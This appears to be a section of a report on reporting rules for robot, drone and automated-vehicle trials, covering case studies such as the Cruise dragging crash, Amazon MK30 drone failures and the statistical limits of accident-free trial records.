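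In the European Union and Britain, anyone who knows of an accident or serious incident, such as the broken arm, must notify the national accident investigators without delay. A report to the aviation authority is due within 72 hours. Reporting duties are wider for drones that need a certificate or declaration, and include some events without injuries. An organisation that finds a real or potential safety risk generally has 30 days to send the authority its preliminary analysis and three months to send the final one. Investigators publish their final reports, but the authorities keep the details of ordinary occurrence reports confidential.

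### Automated vehicles on public roads

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window prevents a last-moment takeover from hiding the system's part in a crash. In Tempe, the operator switched off Uber's system by taking the steering wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the pedestrian.

NHTSA amended the order in 2025, effective 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the amendment eased some duties but kept the basic structure, after speculation that the government would repeal the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one day for a first report and ten for an update. According to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025), companies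 no longer have to report some minor crashes.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says officials wanted to streamline reporting. A five-day deadline gives a company time to study its logs before it reports, so the first report may be more accurate. But cars with the same software can keep driving in the meantime, and the added accuracy isn't worth that risk if the fault is likely to recur.

California's own rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, used to give companies 10 days to report any collision on a public road that caused injury or property damage, however slight. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the April 2026 rules ties collision reporting to the federal order and limits it to crashes in California. If the federal $1,000 limit now applies to state reports, companies no longer have to report a $400 scrape.

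### A ground robot on private land

None of these systems covers a ground robot that hits a walker in a private field. The robot is not an aircraft, and NHTSA's order concerns motor vehicles on publicly accessible roads. The testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also apply to public roads. Workplace law is the remaining possible source of a reporting duty.

In the United States, an employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours if an accident at work puts an employee in hospital. The employer would have to report a robot that put its own safety operator in hospital, but not one that broke a walker's arm, because the walker is not an employee. Federal OSHA rules do not cover employees of state universities, though some states run their own schemes that do.

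British law is stricter. The employer must report any work-related accident that injures a member of the public if the person goes straight from the site to hospital for treatment. But the form is designed for workplace injuries in general, so an inspector may learn that "a machine struck a walker" without learning which software was driving the machine or whether other robots run the same version.

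### The same events as near misses

If a passer-by steps aside and the robot misses them by half a metre, the event may count as a near miss, which the Department of Defense defines as an undesired event that "under slightly different circumstances" would have caused harm or loss. The department does not require the services to treat such events as near misses under their own guidance, only to consider doing so.

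Under the ordinary small-drone rule, a pilot does not have to report an accident to the FAA if nobody is hurt and nothing but the drone is damaged. But the NTSB has told operators that a true fly-away is a failure of the flight controls, which they must report immediately. A drone that loses its link and then follows its programmed routine does not count as a fly-away. In the EU and Britain, reporting a near miss with a low-risk drone is usually voluntary unless a crewed aircraft was involved.

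A car company doesn't have to report a failed trial to NHTSA unless there is a crash. California may still receive a record if the car braked hard or a fault forced the test driver to take over. If the same kind of event happens on private land, an American company doesn't have to report it to any regulator. A British company has to report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, but a runaway robot that hits nothing is not one of them.

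Recording only injuries loses a lot of evidence. In the earlier example of the faulty throttle, somebody was in the way in one surge out of 20, so such a system would miss about 19 surges for each one it recorded.

### What a useful report holds

When a military mishap is serious enough to be reported to the Pentagon, the notification must give the date, place, casualties, causes and corrective actions, among other things. It does not have to include the software version or the hours the robot had run. A military safety report may record those details elsewhere, but a team writing its own form should ask for them directly.

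| Record | What it helps an engineer find out |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and boundary file | Which other robots may have the same fault |
| Raw sensor data and the robot's own map | Whether the robot failed to detect the person or misjudged the person's path |
| Timed commands from the software, operator and safeguards | What was controlling the robot, and whether the stop worked |
| Weather, light, ground and radio conditions | Whether another team can reproduce the event |
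| Hours, distance and number of runs with that version | How often the fault occurs |
| Interventions, and what would probably have happened without them | How much the trial depended on people to stay safe |

If a foundation model runs the robot, the report should also include records such as the exact instruction the robot received. For every kind of robot, the team should copy the logs before anyone restarts it, because a restart may overwrite them.

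*Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* (2022) describes an FAA form that covers much more than injuries, including link losses long enough to trigger a response, parachute failures, and unexpected activations of the flight termination system. With enough answers about unexpected activations, a regulator can learn how often safeguards bring down healthy aircraft, which accident reports alone might not show.

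### Why counts mislead

A rate is a count divided by exposure, such as hours or miles. Two injuries in 10,000 hours are a better record than one in 500 hours. The Naval Safety Command (2026) publishes both counts and rates. By 11 August, the US Navy had recorded 13 Class A aviation mishaps in the 2026 financial year, up from 10 at the same point a year earlier. The count rose by 30 per cent, but the rate per 100,000 flight hours rose by 35 per cent, from 1.55 to 2.09, because the Navy had flown fewer hours.

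Two of the 13 involved unmanned aircraft. The rates for all aircraft and for crewed aircraft alone both imply about 620,000 flight hours, so readers can't calculate a separate rate for drones from these figures. Even a correct rate can mislead if it combines hours from different conditions, because 1,000 hours in an empty field show little about how a robot behaves near people.

NHTSA's crash data have no matching mileage, and the counts also have problems. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash and that it cannot always match the reports. NHTSA also says some companies classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse.

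California's disengagement reports included the miles driven. A disengagement occurs when an automated car leaves autonomous mode during a test, often because the driver takes over. The reports that California DMV (2026) released in February covered more than 9 million test miles. Journalists and investors often used disengagement figures to rank companies, but a low count can result from good software, easy roads or a driver who waits too long to take over.

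Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles. Company A's cautious drivers take over 100 times, and two of those takeovers prevent a collision. Company B's drivers take over only 10 times, but eight of those takeovers prevent a collision. Judged by the number of takeovers, Company B appears ten times better, although its cars needed a driver to prevent a collision four times as often. Publishing this number also gives a company a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

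California has dropped these reports because, according to the DMV, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report cases in which a test driver took over because a malfunction or degraded performance kept the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. After the industry objected, the DMV removed a requirement to explain the cause of each hard-braking event.

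The new measure excludes routine takeovers, but it may also exclude some dangerous ones. If every sensor and computer is working but the software steers the car towards a pedestrian, a company could decide that nothing malfunctioned. A better measure would count the takeovers that prevented harm. Engineers can estimate how many did by replaying the logs in simulation to see what the car would have done, although they have to assume how the pedestrian would have reacted.

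### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. The car was in regular operation rather than on test, but the federal order that requires companies to report such crashes also covers test cars.

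Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company also met California's DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play the full video but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

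The dragging showed that the Cruise car had made a dangerous decision of its own after the collision, and that every car with the same software might do the same. Without it, the crash appeared to be one that a human driver had caused and in which the Cruise car had braked and stopped. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

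Cruise sent its first report on time, so a regulator that checked only the deadline and whether the form was filled in would have found nothing wrong. A stronger rule would require the complete log and video, from before the first hazard until someone had made the vehicle safe. California's DMV can now request specific information about an incident, but that helps only if officials already suspect that something is missing.

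### Confidential or public?

The argument for confidentiality is that witnesses who fear the consequences keep quiet. The safety operator in the Tempe crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so another operator who looked away before an accident would have good reason not to admit it to anyone who might tell the police. The Department of Defense justifies its secrecy by the need to find the cause of an accident quickly and accurately, before it happens again.

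In the United States, pilots, including drone pilots, can send safety reports to NASA, which removes names and puts the reports in a public database so that others can learn from them. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

Publishing incident reports lets other teams look for the same fault and lets people near a trial judge a risk they did not choose. Published figures also let outsiders put pressure on an organisation. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren released data showing that the Pentagon's rate of Class A aviation mishaps had generally risen between 2020 and 2024. A company's own summary is not enough, as the Cruise case shows.

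These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. A witness's confession needs protection, but a software version or a braking command has less claim to it. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold such facts after an injury, though companies have been able to ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the written crash account.

Accident reports are harder to anonymize for experimental robots than for airliners. The Department of Defense does not release safety reports on some mishaps because they are too distinctive to disguise. If only one company is testing a certain kind of robot, almost any description of an accident identifies the company. A developer in that position can still warn others by publishing the fault, the affected software and the conditions that trigger the fault, without describing the accident or the people involved.

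## What have these protocols caught and missed?

Robots under test crash fairly often but seldom hurt anyone, mainly because testers keep people off the ground beneath them. The safeguards have been less effective against fire, and testing has missed some faults that appeared only when the robot was working among the public. Nobody reported an injury in any of the seven cases below.

| Case | What failed | What protected people | Result | What changed |
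|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A jet drone, California, April 2026 | The autopilot's figure for weight and balance | A remote company airfield | Aircraft destroyed | Software fix, then more flights |
| Two Amazon MK30 drones, Oregon, December 2024 | Altitude reading after a software update | A closed test range | Both fell about 60 metres | Amazon paused test flights and altered the software |
| Ghost X helicopter drone, Germany, January 2025 | A rotor | Apparently luck | Crash near soldiers | The maker fixed the fault |
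| Anvil interceptor drone, Oregon, August 2025 | Not public | A test site | About 9 hectares burned | Not public |
| Two Altius drones, U.S. Air Force tests, November 2025 | Not public | An air base, for at least one | Both crashed | Not public |
| Two driverless cars, California, 2007 | Detection of a slow-moving vehicle | Empty cars on a closed course | Low-speed collision | The teams published a joint analysis |
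| Amazon delivery drone, Michigan, November 2026 | Still under investigation, after a cable strike | Apparently luck | Drone on a garage roof | Investigations are open |

### Crashes over empty ground

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the U.S. Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026, eight months after the type's first flight, one crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. According to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), nobody was hurt and "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". The company did not name the safeguards, but the most important was probably that the jet was flying over empty desert.

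*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) attributes the total loss of a YFQ-42A to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed on 21 May.

The autopilot uses nonlinear inversion, which starts with the movement the aircraft should make and works backwards through a mathematical model of the aircraft to find how far to move each control surface. If the model has the wrong centre of gravity (balance point), the control surfaces move by the wrong amount. As an invented example, if the wings produce 30,000 newtons of lift and the true centre of gravity is 10 centimetres behind the calculated one, the lift pushes the nose up with a turning force of 3,000 newton metres (30,000 × 0.1) that is not included in the autopilot's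 calculation. A tail 4 metres further back would need an extra 750 newtons of force to cancel it. An autopilot can correct such an error once its sensors show the nose rising, but it has little time just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground.

The fault was in a new autopilot designed for hard manoeuvres. It had made only about 43 flights, compared with almost 700,000 for the standard autopilot, according to the company's president, quoted in Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The standard autopilot's long record was therefore little help in judging the new one. The "AI pilot" is separate software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), so the accident is not evidence against it.

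Earlier testing missed the fault, although a ground test might have found it. Engineers can put an aircraft on scales with different amounts of fuel and payload, and compare the measured balance point with the autopilot's figure. This would miss the error if it arose only in flight, for example as the aircraft burned fuel.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms). In December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when an MK30 cut power to its propellers 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres, over a taxiway, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Without air resistance, the first drone would have hit the ground at about 36 metres per second (130 kilometres per hour).

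The software had registered the drones as already landed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Accounts differ on whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, which measures distance with a laser, more prone to errors in rain. But the NTSB's final report said there was no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

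Amazon's earlier drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed a landing by touch, but the company had removed them from the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lidar wrongly reports a landing once in 10,000 flights and a squat switch sticks in the "landed" position once in 1,000. If the software stops the propellers only when both signals indicate a landing, and the faults are independent, it would stop them in mid-air once in 10 million flights. However, a broken switch could leave the propellers turning after a real landing, so the crew would need another way to stop them.

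The range protected people from both crashes, but the second may have been avoidable. If both drones had the same software, the first crash was a reason to keep the others on the ground. Even if the second drone was already flying, four minutes may have been enough to move it away from the taxiway.

Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton in February 2025 during a test of its "safe contingent landing", a routine that looks for a clear spot to land when something goes wrong. Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the drone, descended and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed.

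The MK30 may have been able to handle either obstacle alone, but it could not handle both at once. The trial damaged a drone, but it was useful because it revealed this problem. The unplanned second take-off is also a good reason to stay away from a stopped robot until the crew has cut its power.

### Trials with people nearby

Operational trials and military exercises put people close to the robot, so testers cannot rely on an empty area to protect them. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small helicopter drone made by the defence company Anduril, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a U.S. Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem that it said it had since fixed, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Developers would normally find and fix such a fault in testing before soldiers stood near the drone. If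 a unit has to try an unproven drone, it can keep everyone but the operator under cover during take-off and landing.

Support crews face a similar danger. In U.S. Navy tests of drone boats, a malfunction capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the water, according to the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025).

Driverless cars built by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell University collided at low speed in November 2007 during the Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA held on a closed former air base in California. Both cars were empty, and both finished the race afterward. The two teams compared their logs and published *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (2008). They found that the software had trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles and failed to anticipate what the other car would do. It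 also gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping clear of the other car.

The closed course kept people safe during the collision, and the engineers learned from the logs. But the same weaknesses could kill somebody on an open road. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software also failed to predict the path of another road user, a pedestrian, and there was no cleared area to protect her.

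### Fires

A drone that crashes in an empty field can still start a fire. In June 2021, an Amazon drone's motors failed during a test flight in eastern Oregon, and it fell 160 feet (49 metres). Its lithium battery caught fire and several acres of wheat stubble burned, according to DroneXL (2022), citing an FAA report.

A similar fire had already occurred in March 2018, when a defence contractor's reconnaissance drone weighing 150 to 200 pounds (about 70 to 90 kilograms) crashed soon after taking off from Pendleton's airport and set wheat stubble alight. NWPB's *Defense Contractor Stops Drone Testing After Crash And Fire In Pendleton* reports that firefighters contained the blaze fairly easily. The range required the operator to meet certain conditions before flying again, according to UAS Vision's *Mishap at Pendleton UAS Range Starts Fire*.

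In August 2025 an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres (9 hectares), according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Bizhankook identifies the drone as an Anvil and says it crashed at a test site. A circle of that area has a radius of about 170 metres, which is farther than many small drones would travel in a fall.

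Fire can also spread far beyond a test range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone on UTTR Causes Massive Fire* describes an older case in which a drone hit the ground on the Utah Test and Training Range and started a brush fire that burned about 32,000 acres (13,000 hectares) and forced residents of about 25 homes to evacuate. A circle of that area would have a radius of more than 6 kilometres, so no practical safety margin could have contained the fire. Officials blamed its spread on dry, windy conditions, which range staff could have checked before the flight.

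The operators of a range that has already had a stubble fire know about the hazard. Mowing or ploughing under the flight path, keeping a fire crew on site and stopping flights on dry, windy days would reduce the damage from a crash, whatever caused it, and would cost little compared with the aircraft.

### Faults that testing did not find

A test range has its own weather, soil and obstacles, so a robot can do well there but fail somewhere else. Amazon began commercial flights of its MK30 drone in Texas and Arizona in November 2024. It did not discover that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors until it flew the drone in the Arizona desert. It paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. Amazon said crashes in December 2024 were "not the primary reason" for the pause, according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test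 Crash*. A company could look for this kind of fault before release by blowing dust under the drone as it descends.

In October 2025 an MK30 hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A second MK30 hit the same crane while its operator was investigating the first crash. FLYING reports that both drones suffered battery fires and that Amazon briefly paused its service in Arizona. A crane that arrived that morning may not be on a map, so the drone has to detect it or receive a warning. As at Pendleton, the first crash did not prevent the second, but this time somebody was working at the site.

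The next month, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it took off after a delivery in Waco, Texas. The drone damaged its propellers but made a safe contingent landing, and Amazon reported the incident itself. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

On 20 November 2026, almost exactly a year later, an Amazon drone crashed onto a garage roof in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* (Carmody, 2026) reports that nobody on the ground was injured. After making a delivery, the drone had struck a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and become entangled in power lines, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). This time both the FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation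 Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

Thin cables are an obvious weakness to look for, because a drone that avoids large obstacles may still miss them. Investigators may still find that the two cable strikes had different causes. If a camera spreads a 90-degree view over 2,000 pixels, a cable 1 centimetre thick is little more than one pixel wide at 10 metres, while a cart 1 metre wide covers about 127. A test with a cart therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the drone detects cables. Testers could hang dummy cables of several thicknesses, against both sky and trees, and measure how close the drone comes before it reacts.

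The Waco strike damaged only some propellers and a cable. If the Michigan crash turns out to have the same cause, a fuller investigation of the Waco strike might have prevented it.

Safeguards work best against outcomes that testers can foresee without knowing the cause. Testers at Pendleton did not have to predict the altitude fault to know that a drone might fall, and keeping people off the ground below protects them whatever causes the fall. Testers have no such general safeguard for dust, cranes and cables. They have to think of each hazard and include it on the range, or restrict the robot to places that resemble the range.

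### What the public record leaves out

Most of the faults these protocols catch never become public. When an engineer finds and fixes a dangerous fault during bench testing, there is no accident to report and journalists have no reason to write about it.

One such success became public only because Anduril was defending itself against critical coverage. During an Altius trial, routine checks at a separate site revealed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil in a potentially dangerous way. Anduril paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later, according to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. This is the company's own account, but it describes what a protocol should do, which is to catch a hazard, give someone the authority to stop, and keep the trial from resuming until the team has fixed the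 problem.

A ground test may also have spared Anduril an accident in the air. In August 2025, the engine of its Fury, an uncrewed fighter that competes with the YFQ-42A, sucked in a foreign object and was damaged before the aircraft had flown.

To see how much unreported successes matter, suppose a team finds 100 dangerous faults. It catches 90 in bench tests, nine cause crashes on a test range, and one causes a crash in customer use. If the press reports the customer crash and three of the range crashes, the public hears about four failures but not about the 90 faults the team caught before they could cause a crash.

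Secrecy also hides failures. After the 2018 crash, the FAA and the Pendleton range released almost no information, according to the Associated Press (2018). In 2022 two news organisations had to request FAA records to learn how often drones crashed there. *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (Banse and Sierra, 2022) found ten crashes since 2018 serious enough for a federal report. Nearly all involved Amazon's drone, which had crashed almost monthly between May 2021 and February 2022.

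Amazon replied that it expected such events because it used a closed, private facility to test its drones "to their limits and beyond". The range's manager, Darryl Abling, called the crashes "a drop in the ocean" and said it would take a significant number of them to reach 0.1 per cent of flights. But he expected 15,000 to 17,000 flights in 2022, more than double the 2021 total, so the range had at most about 8,500 flights in 2021. If Amazon had about seven crashes between May and December 2021, the rate was at least 0.08 per cent, close to Abling's threshold. The flight total includes other companies' flights, so Amazon's own rate was probably higher. A crash every thousand flights or so may be acceptable over a wheat field with a fire crew nearby, but not over a suburb.

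Anduril's figures are even harder to interpret. In a November 2025 Air Force test over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an Altius drone released from an aircraft nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in another test soon afterwards. Anduril told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Elsewhere the company wrote that it fails "a lot", but that the reported cases were a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests.

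Both statements may be true, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The company-wide total is also a poor comparison, because successful tests of other products do not show that the Altius is reliable. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock down a company that disrupts their industry. Competitors may well have passed the stories to journalists, but that does not affect whether the drones crashed.

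Which accidents get documented also depends on the reporting rules. Federal investigators described the February 2025 MK30 crash in detail partly because the drone had an experimental airworthiness certificate, so substantial damage alone could count as an accident. A runaway farm robot wrecked in a private field would leave no such record. The shortage of published reports of ground-robot accidents is therefore weak evidence that ground robots are safer.

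### The argument over fast testing

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, defended the YFQ-42A programme after the crash. He said the response to the crash validated the programme's approach of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. In other words, it is better to lose an aircraft in a trial than to discover the same fault when a squadron depends on it. He also said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward".

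In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends iterative and continuous testing, so it does not oppose flying early and often. But it also recommends assurance cases and extensive simulation, and notes that nobody knows how software with hidden workings will perform in untested situations. The disagreement is therefore over how much a team should know before each flight, and whether it should treat crashes as a normal way to learn the rest.

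Helfrich's trade works only if the trial reveals a fault that would otherwise have reached service and that no cheaper test would have revealed. Helfrich said that the team had "pushed the envelope", which describes a crash in a violent, high-speed turn better than it describes a crash just after take-off caused by a weight-and-balance error. To use invented figures, a $200,000 ground check with a 1 in 20 chance of saving a $20 million aircraft would save $1 million on average, five times its cost, so it would be worth doing even if no crash could hurt anyone.

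The response to the crash supports Helfrich's view more strongly. The programme stopped flying the YFQ-42A for about six weeks and had the software fix reviewed before it resumed. Meanwhile, airmen flew the competing Anduril aircraft, so the Air Force kept learning. The two Amazon drones that fell four minutes apart make a weaker case for fast testing, because nothing learned from the first fall could be applied to the second flight.

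Skipping steps can also make a failure harder to understand. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril planned to fly its uncrewed fighter semi-autonomously from the start, which it said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. This saves time if the flights go well, but if the first one had crashed, engineers would have had to investigate both a new airframe and new autonomous software as possible causes.

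Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. Anduril argues that an 85 per cent solution now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late to matter. Its early Ghost drones struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and the company redesigned them using what it learned there. Another year of flights without realistic jamming would probably not have revealed how serious the problem was. But soldiers relied on those drones while Anduril was learning, which is the kind of operational risk Helfrich wants to avoid. It would have been better to test the drones against realistic jamming on a range first.

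Fast testing is right when a crash can damage only the robot, and the team has already done the easy checks and can afford to lose the robot. A small drone over ploughed land can meet these conditions within a few days of a software change. Caution is right when soldiers, customers or passers-by are within reach, or when many robots share the same software. It is also right after any unexplained crash, even one on an empty range, because the next robot may have the same fault.

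Commercial pressure makes it harder for a team to stop. General Atomics and Anduril were competing for a production contract when the YFQ-42A crashed, and General Atomics' president told Trimble, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." A failed trial may also have little effect on what the customer buys. The Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the same day as the Air Force's Altius demonstration, so the result can hardly have influenced the purchase.

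## How much does an accident-free trial prove?

An accident-free trial puts an upper limit on how often the robot fails. The limit is often too high to be reassuring, and it applies only to the software and conditions the team tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails at a constant rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is:

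chance of no failures = e^(−λn)

The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

upper limit = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 hours without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.01 failures per hour, as in the farmland example. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. The 95 per cent means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the trial without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this robot's failure rate is below the limit.

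To fly over a suburb, the farmland drone would need a crash rate of no more than 0.0001 per hour. A team needs 30,000 hours without a crash to support that limit, which takes about 188 days with 20 robots running 8 hours a day. A single crash in those hours raises the limit that the trial can support by more than half.

| Failures seen | Upper limit | Limit after 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 0.010 per hour |
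| 1 | 4.74 / n | 0.016 per hour |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 0.021 per hour |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 0.026 per hour |

The team has to count all its hours and failures. If it restarts its count after each failure without changing the robot, it will eventually record 300 failure-free hours with almost any robot.

### When the rule does not hold

The car industry uses the same reasoning. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no part has broken. The example sets the test distance for a car with automatic emergency braking on the assumption that needless braking occurs independently and at a constant rate. These assumptions often do not hold in outdoor trials.

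Hours are not independent if the robots share a cause of failure. Twenty robots in one field have the same weather and the same satellites overhead. If a fault appears only on days when satellite positions drift, the team has only 188 chances to see it in 188 days, however many robots it runs. Under the rule, the fault could still appear on up to one day in 63, and all 20 robots could fail on that day.

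A software update can reset the count of accident-free hours. If a team changes the navigation software after 250 clean hours and then runs 50 more, the new version has only 50 clean hours, and the upper limit on its accident rate is 0.06 per hour instead of 0.01. Regression tests may catch a new fault, but the earlier hours still don't count toward the new version. Amazon's two drones fell at Pendleton because of an update, despite the hours flown on earlier software. This problem is especially common in developmental trials because each fix creates a new version.

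The test conditions also have to resemble those of later use. A robot that never fails in dry weather but fails once in every five hours of rain would pass a 300-hour trial in a dry summer, and the team would report a limit of 0.01 failures per hour. In a place where it rains one hour in ten, the robot would fail 0.02 times per hour, twice the reported limit. If the trial had included 10 hours of rain without a failure, the limit for rain would still be 0.3 per hour.

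Finally, the limit holds only if observers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true limit is 6/n. Observers also need to record the type of each failure. A safety monitor can fail by stopping the robot needlessly or by missing a hazard, and a log that records only "four failures" does not show which happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Needless stops can also be hard to recognise, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary.

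### How far would automated cars have to drive?

The best-known version of this argument is about cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

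Showing that the cars are better takes much longer, because real cars will have some crashes and the team has to distinguish a small improvement from luck. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95 per cent confidence. In the second row, the test must also have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
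|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars' death rate were only 5 per cent lower than that of human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles. Even these figures are optimistic because they are based on a fixed, exactly known human death rate, when the actual rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, which would still leave some uncertainty.

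### What larger driving records have shown

At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of about 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap as large as the one in serious crashes, so showing it did not require the billions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a modest reduction in deaths.

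Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction was 71 per cent in Los Angeles but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

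Researchers can also use the records to compare types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Kusano and colleagues divided crashes over 56.7 million Waymo miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48 per cent.

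Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that Waymo's cars were no worse. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Serious injuries in a single city are also too rare. In an earlier update, Waymo calculated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. By the formula above, that driver would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none.

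The results also apply only to places and conditions like those in the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo combines miles from many software versions, which is reasonable for measuring its service's overall effect but does not show that the next version is safe. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

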